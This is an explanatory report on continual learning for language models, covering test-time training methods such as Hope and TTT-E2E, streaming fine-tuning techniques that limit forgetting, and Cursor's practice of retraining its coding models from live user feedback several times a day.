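An ordinary Transformer works at two extreme speeds. Its attention takes in every new token, while the layers that hold its general knowledge never change after release. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose filling the range between them. Their *continuum memory system* replaces each of the fixed layers with a chain of blocks, and each block changes its weights θ once every *C* tokens:

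θnew = θold − Σ η ∇*L*(θold; *x*ₜ)

The sum runs over the last *C* tokens *x*ₜ, and *L* is the error on the model's task, such as predicting the next token. The block stays the same between updates.

Suppose three blocks have *C* set to 512, 2,048 and 8,192. Over a report of 8,192 tokens, the first block updates 16 times, the second four times and the third once. The first can adapt to the current page, while the third changes only in response to the whole report. If the first block loses information, a slower one may still hold it. Outer training also links the blocks' starting values, so lost knowledge can return to the faster blocks.

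Their model, Hope, puts this chain after a modified version of Titans that learns, while reading, how to produce its own keys, values and learning rates. Behrouz and colleagues trained models with about 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and compared them on Wikipedia text and on eight tests of language and common sense:

| Model | Perplexity | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.92 | 53.4% |
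| Test-time training layers (Sun and colleagues) | 18.42 | 55.6% |
| Titans | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Hope | 14.39 | 58.0% |

The chain of blocks contributes only part of Hope's lead. Removing it lowered the average score by 0.8 points, while preventing the memory from adapting how it produces values lowered the score by 3.0 points.

The Transformer remained better than Hope at finding exact details. In texts of 16,000 tokens, it retrieved a long random identifier 40.8% of the time, compared with 24.8% for Hope. When the text contained several labelled items and the model had to retrieve one of them, the Transformer scored 61.4% and Hope 14.8%. A version of Hope that kept full attention and added the chain of blocks did about as well as the Transformer on both tasks.

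Other experiments are closer to continual learning. Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights to the new design, which took another 15 billion tokens of training. The converted models learned to sort customers' queries and encyclopedia articles into categories that arrived in stages. They were more accurate than the same models using in-context learning alone, and beat a well-known method that protects important weights from change. In another test, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, from material in its input. With in-context learning alone, performance collapsed when the languages came one after the other. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the performance of in-context learning on each language separately.

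On one test of reasoning over long texts, Hope still performed well at 10 million tokens, but only after being fine-tuned for the test. Behrouz and colleagues argue that its updates take little compute because few blocks change at a time. They acknowledge that Hope uses more memory than some competing methods, and give this as one of their reasons for leaving those methods out of the comparison. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, interviewed for IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, thought the results did not solve forgetting but suggested that spreading updates over several timescales could reduce it.

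### Learning from the next word directly

Predicting values from keys is only a proxy for what a language model has to do. Tandon and colleagues instead trained the fast weights on next-token prediction, the same task as in pretraining. Researchers had earlier tried this as *dynamic evaluation*, but their outer training prepared the model to do well without any further learning. In the newer method, *TTT-E2E* (for "end-to-end"), outer training optimizes the starting weights for performance after the inner steps.

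The model can attend to the last 8,000 tokens and updates its weights after every 1,000. Only the last quarter of its layers change, and each of these has an extra block that stays fixed to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. The largest version has 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens.

At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted text from books slightly better than a Transformer with full attention, and processed its input 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and another recurrent design, Gated DeltaNet, fell further behind the Transformer as texts got longer, while TTT-E2E kept its lead. However, training was 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary Transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers do most of their pretraining. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an already trained Transformer to avoid most of the extra training time, but they had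 not tried it.

The researchers also hid a passkey in a long irrelevant text and asked each model to repeat it. The table gives the share of correct answers, along with the share of the text that fits in an 8,000-token window:

| Length of text | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Window alone, no learning steps | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
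| Share of text inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

TTT-E2E seems to have found the passkey only when it was still in the window, so the learning steps preserved almost nothing of it. Tandon and colleagues expected this weakness, because compression leaves out details that look irrelevant. They compare the method to a student who has forgotten the lecturer's exact words but kept the intuition. This would be a serious limitation for an accountant's assistant, which has to recall exact details such as invoice numbers.

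TTT-E2E's lead in prediction was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had taken a single learning step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because an ordinary Transformer's weights have to suit every position in a long text, whereas TTT-E2E's only have to suit the next 1,000 tokens before they change. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), which proposes a competing method, adds that the lead stays roughly constant over the first 8,000 tokens. If the model were learning more from the text than attention does, the lead should grow. Beyond 8,000 tokens, the learning steps clearly help, because a model with the same window and no learning steps falls well behind.

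According to calculations in the same paper, TTT-E2E would have to hold about 52% more data per conversation than a Transformer at 8,000 tokens, but only about a tenth as much as a Transformer at 128,000 tokens, because the Transformer's store grows with the text and TTT-E2E's does not. But each conversation has its own fast weights, which the chip has to read separately. This is a smaller version of the problem that makes private weights for each customer expensive.

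### Adding fast weights to existing models

A developer with a finished model would prefer not to start again. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, from ByteDance and Peking University, therefore turn weights that the model already has into fast weights. Transformers alternate attention with blocks that store general knowledge. Feng and colleagues let the last set of weights in some of these blocks change during reading and keep the rest fixed. After each chunk of text, the update is

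*W*new = *W*old + η *V*ᵀ*Z*

where *Z* is the block's internal activity on that chunk and *V* is a target built partly from the tokens that came next. If "the Supplier" is followed by "Acme" early in a contract, the update makes "Acme" more likely the next time "the Supplier" appears. Under simplifying assumptions, Feng and colleagues prove that this raises the score of the correct next token and leaves the others almost unchanged. The older target, which describes the current token, has almost no effect on the correct one.

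This rule adds each new association without first subtracting what the weights already predict, unlike the rule used by Sun and colleagues. With the earlier example's numbers, *W* would rise by 0.5 each time the pair appeared, and the rule alone would not stop it at 2.

Feng and colleagues added the method to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, through further training that they describe as needing relatively little compute. They report better results on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens. Updates worked best on chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens, which are large enough for the updates to run efficiently. They also trained models from scratch on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and these outperformed models using other test-time training methods. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) keeps the same kind of update but takes the target from the model's own representation of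 the next position.

Most of the other work from 2026 is smaller in scale. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) uses models with 124 and 760 million weights on texts of 32,000 tokens, and warns that a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at retrieving facts from it. *Modular TTT* (2026) compares design choices in models with 160 and 410 million weights, then trains selected versions on 100 billion tokens. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes its largest run, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, as only a feasibility check. That run scored 58.1% on retrieval, up from 43.6% for a run on 15 billion tokens, but it also used longer training texts, so the extra data may not explain all the gain.

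"Training" may also be the wrong word. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, show that many methods based on keys and values are a form of *linear attention*, which needs less computation than ordinary attention and keeps a running total of what it has read. Sun and colleagues had already proved this for the simplest case, where *W* starts at 0, η is ½ and every gradient uses the starting weights. *W* is then the sum of each value multiplied by its key. Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers do not really memorise at test time, and they use the result to make the layers simpler and faster. Their argument concerns key-value methods, so it does not directly cover TTT-E2E. But it suggests that we can infer little about how much a model has learned, and nothing about how long the learning will last, from its memory being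 called "weights".

### Resetting the weights or keeping them

Most of these methods discard what they learn. In the usual procedure, described in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026), the fast weights return to their starting values when a conversation ends. The layers in *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) likewise train a new set of weights for every input. Behrouz and colleagues call test-time training a kind of in-context learning whose knowledge disappears with the context. This is more accurate than the description in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that credits test-time training with "training's persistence", which is misleading for any method that resets its weights.

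If continual learning means lasting change from use, test-time training with a reset does not qualify, even though the weights change. It lets a session run longer or use less compute. The clerk who corrected her assistant in the morning might still see the benefit that afternoon, after her words had left the attention window. But TTT-E2E could easily lose the figure 45 and keep only the general style of her invoices. The reset would erase whatever remained by the next day, and nothing the model learned from her would reach another customer.

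The software could save the fast weights instead, and sometimes this helps. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot that adapted to a video stream of its own workstation and improved much more without resets, because each moment resembled the one before. A conversation with a new customer is less likely to resemble the last one. Outer training also optimizes the starting weights for texts of limited length, so the same update steps might no longer work after a year.

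*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) tested a model without resetting its fast weights as it read 4 million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including mathematics, law and medical research. Its predictions improved on each new field, but it often forgot earlier fields as text from later ones replaced what it had stored.

Hope comes closer to a solution because its slow blocks can preserve what its fast blocks lose, and in the translation test some learning survived a change of language. But that test took place within one experiment, and in one version of the design every block returns to its starting values when its context ends. A newer system from the same Google group is meant to make the learning last. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" framework that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented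 on 27 October 2026. While awake, the model holds new information in fast memory. During sleep it takes no input, copies that information into previously unused weights attached to its slower blocks, and clears the fast memory. It then generates practice examples that mix different subjects and trains on the best of them. In the reported results, the model lost almost none of its earlier languages when it learned new ones. The reported tests also covered mathematical reasoning on an open model with 8 billion weights.

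*CLAM*, the system in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026), also keeps what it learns. After each conversation, it converts the content into a small set of extra weights without gradient steps. On a test of memory over long chat histories, these weights alone scored about 15%, compared with 5 to 8% for fine-tuning on the history. In a separate test with histories of different lengths, test-time training scored below 5% at every length. The complete system, which can also look up stored text, scored 29 to 44 points higher than the methods that relied on weights alone, so much of its performance evidently came from the stored text.

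Both systems make their lasting changes between uses, so they are not strictly test-time training. They are closer to regularly fine-tuning a model on what happened in deployment.

### Evidence from products and at scale

No frontier laboratory appears to have confirmed that it uses test-time training, with or without a reset, in a commercial language model. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* reported in May 2026 that commercial assistants overwhelmingly keep their weights frozen and rely on text for memory. Search Engine Journal discusses what would follow from Google's sleep framework "if this design ships". A laboratory could be using such a method without announcing it.

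The closest example of large-scale use is a simpler relative of the method by Sun and colleagues. When the memory is linear, their method becomes an existing design called DeltaNet. Tandon and colleagues note that an extended version, Gated DeltaNet, has been part of a large model called Kimi Linear. This is good evidence that a simple form of the update can run at scale to process long texts, but it does not show that a model can carry lessons from one session to the next.

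The largest TTT-E2E model is far from commercial scale. Olmo 3 Think 32B, which is small compared with the leading systems, has about 11 times as many weights and processed about 34 times as many tokens in pretraining. Since training compute grows roughly with the product of the two, Olmo's pretraining took more than 350 times as much compute. Tandon and colleagues expect their method to follow the same trend as full attention in large commercial runs, but its lead shrank slightly as their models grew. They also had not tested it after instruction fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which every commercial assistant goes through.

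A convincing test of fast weights in long sessions would compare two models of at least Olmo's size, one with full attention and one with fast weights, trained with equal compute and the same post-training. Both would work on jobs of a million tokens or more, such as maintaining a large program. The fast-weight model would need to finish at least as many jobs at a lower total cost, including jobs that depend on an exact number from the first page. It could use a search tool to find such details if the full-attention model had the same tool.

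For continual learning, the developer would also have to stop resetting the fast weights. The year of accounting work proposed earlier for comparing notes with weight updates could test such a model, with the addition of a copy that reset every night. If the model that kept its fast weights did better than both that copy and the model with searchable notes, without getting worse at anything it could do on the first day, it would have learned something lasting from use and stored it in its weights.

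## Streaming fine-tuning: changing weights from deployment experience

Streaming fine-tuning updates a deployed model's weights often, in small steps, from recent use, and does not reset them. An invoicing assistant that learned this way would apply Monday's correction in every later session without looking up a note. Its developer would first have to turn ordinary work sessions into a *training signal*, which is information about which outputs to make more likely, and then change the weights without damaging the model's existing abilities. Researchers have made more measurable progress on the second problem, partly because they can study it with ready-made training data.

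### How a new lesson overwrites an old one

A hypothetical model with only two weights predicts how many days a document allows for payment. Its prediction is the first weight, plus the second if the document is an invoice the firm sends to a customer. The weights start at 30 and 0, so the model predicts 30 days for everything. That is right for the paper supplier's bills, but the firm gives its own customers 45 days.

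Now the training program takes one step on one customer invoice, with squared error and a learning rate of 0.25. The prediction is 15 days too low, so the gradient is −30 for each weight and both weights rise by 7.5, to 37.5 and 7.5. The prediction for customers is now 45, which is correct. But the prediction for the supplier's bills has also moved, from 30 to 37.5, even though the step used no supplier's bill. Weights of 30 and 15 would have been right for both. The step could not produce them because the gradient depended only on the one invoice and spread the correction over every weight that had contributed to the error.

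A language model has billions of weights, and many of them contribute to many skills. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, calls this kind of overwriting *collision*. Mixing supplier bills into the training data, or letting only the second weight change, could prevent it in the two-weight model. Both methods have versions for full-size language models.

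### Replaying old data

*Replay* adds stored examples from earlier training to each new batch. If the two-weight model alternates between supplier bills and customer invoices, its weights move toward 30 and 15. Chen and colleagues call replay the most direct remedy for forgetting. It works well for continued pretraining, but it needs a lot of storage and raises privacy problems when the old examples are sensitive. An assistant that learned from a firm's accounts would have to keep the firm's invoices to replay them.

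Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay scales badly, because a model with more experience has more to rehearse. Suppose a system learns the same amount each day and also rehearses 5% of everything it learned before. After 20 days it rehearses as much as it learns each day, and after a year it rehearses 18 times as much. A fixed amount of daily replay would avoid this growth, but the system would then rehearse each old lesson less and less often.

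### Changing fewer weights

*Low-rank adapters*, usually known as LoRA, leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. If *W* is a grid of weights, the model uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow grid and *A* is a short, wide one. For a *W* with 2,048 rows and columns and an adapter 32 numbers wide, *B* and *A* together have about 131,000 numbers, or 3% as many as *W*. A developer can delete the adapter and get the original model back exactly. While the adapter is active, however, it affects every calculation that passes through *W*, so old skills can still suffer. Giving each task its own adapter protects the tasks from one another, but then the software has to choose the right adapter and lessons from one task help less with the next.

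Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, wanted much finer control. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one block in the middle of it with a table of a million memory slots. Each token looks up only a few of these slots. Some slots help with nearly all text, for instance by handling grammar, while others are active only for a particular subject. *Sparse memory fine-tuning* changes only the slots that a new text uses unusually heavily. It scores each slot as

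(share of this batch's lookups) × log[(|*B*| + 1) / (*b* + 1)]

where |*B*| is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and *b* is how many of those batches used the slot. The researchers sampled 1,000 batches. If a slot receives 2% of the new batch's lookups but all 1,000 ordinary batches also used it, the logarithm is zero and so is the score. If only nine of them used it, the score is about 0.09. The training program updates the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. To teach the model that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, it had to change only 25 slots.

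The main experiment taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with a batch of paraphrases for each. Scores on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with adapters, and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the model at least as many of the new facts.

The difference is large, but the ordinary model's old ability was weak, scoring about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions in runs with learning rates too low to change anything. The methods also used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, because the researchers chose the best one for each. Sparse fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimiser.

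The method also needs a model with memory slots, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that have already finished pretraining, and reports little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Both papers test their models on factual questions, which a system could also answer by looking up a document. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their real aim is for agents to get better at work such as programming, where it is much less clear what to look up.

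### Staying close to the model's own answers

Forgetting also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For each subject, they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers, trying dozens of settings. With reinforcement learning, the model improved at the new task while its scores on tests of its earlier abilities stayed nearly unchanged. With supervised fine-tuning, it reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of its earlier ability, especially after training on mathematics.

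Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model states a customer's terms as "net 45" 40% of the time, "due in 45 days" 10% of the time and "due in 30 days" the other 50%. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct phrases would ideally keep their proportions, so the model would end up using them 80% and 20% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all read "due in 45 days" would push that phrase toward 100%. Both models are now always right, but they have moved different distances from the original. A standard measure of that distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

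KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) ln[*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

where *p* and *q* are the old and new probabilities of each answer *y*. It is 0.69 for the first model and 2.30 for the second. Most of the extra change taught the second model a preference about wording that nobody needed it to have.

To test this idea, the researchers trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The divergence on the new task accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting. This rose to 96%, more than for anything else they measured, when they swapped the old and new probabilities in the formula. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34 to 58%, which counts against methods that try to prevent forgetting by keeping weights near their old values. The researchers also worked out which labels would solve the digit task with the least divergence.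 Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage comes from the answers the model trains on.

In the language models, the swapped version of the divergence explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the relationship holds at the scale of leading systems, or why a large divergence on one task harms performance on another. The divergence may also be a poor predictor of changes in particular behaviours. In the earlier safety experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers did little to preserve refusals.

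### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, which an ordinary invoice doesn't provide, but a firm may have examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples while keeping the training on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it generates itself. The method runs two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also receives an expert's worked example and computes its own next-word probabilities at each position in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. For the clerk's assistant, the worked example could be an invoice she had already corrected.

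This works only if the model can learn from an example in its context window. On a test of choosing software tools, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with the right example in context. The model with the example in context, which acts as the teacher, also diverged less from the original model (0.68) than a model fine-tuned on the examples did (1.26).

The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, which its training data did not cover. Some test questions asked about the articles directly. Others, such as which countries required humanitarian aid that year, relied on the facts without mentioning them.

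| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain next-word training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article supplied | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as giving the model the article in its context, which is a strong result for a change to the weights. But the model had no earlier information about these events. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, self-distillation did poorly at replacing outdated facts. A teacher that stays close to the old model may be better at adding a fact than at correcting one. That would be a problem for the clerk, since the model already predicts 30 days.

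The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took about four times as long. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but better by four points on a 7-billion-weight model and by seven points on a 14-billion-weight model, presumably because larger models make better use of examples. The student model also sometimes learned odd patterns, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text.

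A more serious problem appears in models that reason at length before they answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on mathematics, giving the teacher full solutions. Average accuracy on three competitions fell for all five. The smallest model dropped from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the least affected model dropped from 61.2% to 60.4%. When the smallest model instead learned from a larger teacher that had not seen the solutions, it improved to 39.2%. When that larger teacher was given the solutions, the smallest model fell to 35.0%, below its original 37.2%.

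A teacher model that already has the solution has little need to write "wait" or "maybe", so the student learns to write them less often. The student doesn't have the solution, yet it loses some of its habit of checking its work. The training hurt performance mainly when the models had room for very long answers, and it often helped at short lengths.

Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to raise a reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its answers became about 9% shorter. Despite the apparent conflict, this result and Kaur and colleagues' could both hold for the same model, because Shenfeld and colleagues tested their model on the kind of question it had trained on, while Kaur and colleagues looked for losses on hard competition problems. A model might get better at the clerk's invoices while getting worse at difficult problems she never gives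 it.

### Finding a lesson in an ordinary session

All these experiments started with answers, facts or scores that someone else supplied. Real sessions are much messier. For example, an assistant drafts an invoice, the clerk writes "no, they get 45 days", the assistant tries again, and the clerk leaves. Training the model on this transcript as plain text would reinforce the wrong draft as well as the right one. The clerk's silence is also hard to interpret, because she may have been satisfied or may have fixed the rest herself.

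One response is to let the model write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced *SEAL*, in which a model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, such as a list of the passage's implications. SEAL fine-tunes an adapter on the self-edit, then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the self-edit improved the answers, the model is trained to write more like it. After this training, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's self-edits worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

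SEAL also learned to choose training settings for ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before the practice. The researchers tested only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, so the improvement is from 8 correct attempts to 29 out of 40. They had chosen puzzles that the small model could solve with the right settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's self-edits can only supply data and settings to a fixed training procedure, although in principle a self-edit could be any program that changes the system.

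SEAL still needs questions with known answers while it learns to write self-edits, and it has to fine-tune and test a model for every attempt, which might be practical overnight. Google's "sleep" framework likewise trains a model between periods of use on practice examples it generates. Self-distillation could offer another form of consolidation, in which a teacher model is given the day's conversations and the student is not. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from users' conversations to future work. Either approach would need a way to select which parts of the day's conversations to remember.

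A user's next message often indicates whether the assistant's last action was good. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these messages to train agents that run on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI assistants. A second model judges several times whether the message suggests that the action was good, bad or neither, and the majority verdict serves as a reward. The second model also checks whether the message contains a usable correction. For example, it would rewrite "you should have checked the file first" as a short hint, but would find nothing to use in "Thanks, looks good". When there is a hint, it is added to the original model's prompt, and the model then acts as the teacher in self-distillation, which provides more detail than the reward alone.

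A bad hint can make the teacher's predictions very different from the student's, so the software writes several hints and picks the one that keeps the teacher's most likely words closest to the student's. In one experiment, picking a hint at random instead raised the number of sessions needed from about 12.5 to 16.1, slightly worse than using no hints at all. The system also limits how much any one word can change the model. Training runs alongside normal use, so users do not have to wait for it.

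To test the system, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users. A student wanted homework help that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated a preference in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the model's first reply suited a user three times running:

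| Method | Three users sharing a system | A separate system for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints together | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores written memories | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

For a single user, changing the weights was no faster than writing notes. It was faster when users shared a model, possibly because their preferences were compatible. Sharing a model would be harder for two clerks if one's firm gives 45 days and the other's gives 30. The preferences were also easy to state in a note, since the software checked for things like bold text, a minimum length and phrases such as "well done!" The experiment shows that ordinary replies can supply a usable signal, but not that the model can learn things a note could not express. Counting sessions also would not reveal any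 loss of other abilities.

### From one update to thousands

A deployed model would have to learn many lessons in a row, each starting from weights that all the earlier ones had changed, so one successful update doesn't show that it could keep learning. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in sequence and found that it kept all three, though they note that on-policy training still causes some forgetting. The main SEAL results above measure how well individual self-edits work, not how well many accumulate.

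Lin and colleagues trained on the longest sequence in these studies. In a second experiment, they split Wikipedia articles into 1,824 passages and trained on them one at a time, without shuffling. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model again learned as much as with the other methods and forgot much less. But the passages were not very varied, because they all came from the source articles for just 100 test questions.

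An 11% loss over 1,000 facts could compound over a longer run. If the model lost the same proportion with every further thousand, it would keep only 31% of its original ability after 10,000 facts. The decline might instead level off once a few fragile answers were lost. A test with 1,000 facts cannot distinguish these possibilities.

On-policy training has a similar gap. It keeps each new version close to the one before, but thousands of small steps in one direction can still move a model far from where it started. In self-distillation, the teacher's weights are usually a running average of the student's, so if the student drifts, the teacher gradually drifts too.

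A busy product would soon exceed the number of sequential updates tested. Wang and colleagues update their model after every 16 samples, so a service that collected a million samples a day would make 62,500 updates a day. Batches of 10,000 would reduce this to 100 a day, but that is still 36,500 a year, about 20 times the longest sequence tested. Larger batches also average over more users, which helps prevent forgetting but makes the process more like ordinary batched retraining.

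### How close weight-based learning is

Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that learning through weights may be closer than people assume. An "overhang" here is an ability that published methods could already provide if someone scaled them up. His main evidence is Titans and Hope, the Google designs whose weights change as they read. He notes that the largest Titans experiment used only 760 million weights and 30 billion tokens. He says it is unclear whether these or other methods will scale, and that the method that succeeds might look quite different from either. Even so, he strongly suspects that several leading laboratories are working on the problem.

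Chen and colleagues, who reviewed work published between 2020 and early 2026, are more cautious. They call current results promising but say that "fundamental challenges persist" in combining new knowledge with old. They also find that different methods suit different stages of training, such as replay for continued pretraining and separate modules for fine-tuning. A deployed assistant would have to absorb facts, skills and preferences from the same stream of work, so it might need several methods at once.

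These positions are compatible because Knoche's claim is about how soon the problem could be solved, while the survey describes what remains unsolved. The fine-tuning results arguably support him better than Titans does. Researchers now have partial solutions to both problems, some of which work on existing models, but they have mostly tested them separately. Lin and colleagues controlled forgetting when the model learned clean, preselected facts, while Wang and colleagues extracted lessons from conversation and measured how fast the model adapted. Knoche's claim is plausible for shared models that learn from carefully chosen data, and a few companies have begun updating commercial models from live use. The evidence is much weaker for an assistant that learns whatever its user teaches it.

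One reader of Knoche's essay thought the main obstacle was data, because models train on books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. The reader suggested that Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, and that nobody would know because nobody had trained it on records of this process. If that is right, better designs alone will not be enough, and companies with large logs of agents at work will have an advantage.

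To find out whether streaming fine-tuning scales, researchers would need to measure how forgetting changes with the number of updates and the size of the model. They could take models with about 1, 8 and 32 billion weights and update each one 100,000 times on lessons that software extracts from a varied stream of real sessions. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 updates, they would test each model on the first lessons, the latest lessons and the abilities it had at the start, including its refusals and its reasoning on hard problems. A second copy of each model would train on the same lessons in shuffled batches, to show how much performance the first copy lost by learning them in sequence.

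The method would scale if the gap between the two copies levelled off as updates accumulated, and at a lower level in larger models, and if the last update were as easy to learn as the first. If the gap kept growing with every tenfold increase in updates, streaming could still keep a model current for a few weeks, but its developer would regularly have to retrain from an older checkpoint.

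## Whether commercial pressure is shortening the update cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains some of those models on what its users do and releases new versions of them several times a day. The large laboratories still take weeks or months between versions. Cursor's approach has attracted investors and imitators, but costs, contracts and safety rules limit how closely other developers can copy it.

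### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor started with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. She can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions programmers accept.

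Wrong suggestions distract people. According to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, handled this with a separate filter. The filter scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that people would reject.

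In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore scores best by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further edits elsewhere in the code.

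The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, then for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made, the new one would have made 790, with 253 accepted instead of 250 and 537 rejected instead of 750. Tab seems to have improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that people didn't want. This makes the product more pleasant to use, but learning when to leave out a suggestion is much less than learning how to do a job.

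### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab's training uses a *policy gradient*, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The direction in which to change the weights θ is

∇*J*(θ) = E[∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) · *R*(*s*, *a*)]

where *J* is the average reward, π is the probability that the model makes suggestion *a* when the code is in state *s*, and *R* is the reward. For each suggestion, the training program finds the change that would make it more likely and multiplies that change by the reward. It then averages the results, so rewarded suggestions become more common and penalised ones rarer.

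The formula is exact only if the suggestions came from the version being updated. Suppose Tab keeps proposing an outdated function name, users reject it all morning, and one update fixes the problem. Training again on the morning's rejections would penalize a mistake the model no longer makes, and those rejections wouldn't show how users respond to its new suggestions. To get on-policy data for the next step, Cursor has to release the new version and see how people respond. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrived.

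Updating quickly is therefore part of the training method, as well as a way to get improvements to customers sooner. This favours companies with many users and control over the product those users work in. A laboratory that sells its model through other firms' software may never find out whether users kept the model's answers.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits whole projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to update all the model's weights. It then runs automated tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if no results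 are significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours. If Cursor ran it without a break, it would produce around 1,750 versions a year.

Composer learns most of its skills in simulated coding projects, and simulations copy a computer much better than they copy the person using it. Live training avoids that weakness because the users are real. Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different groups of users:

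| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

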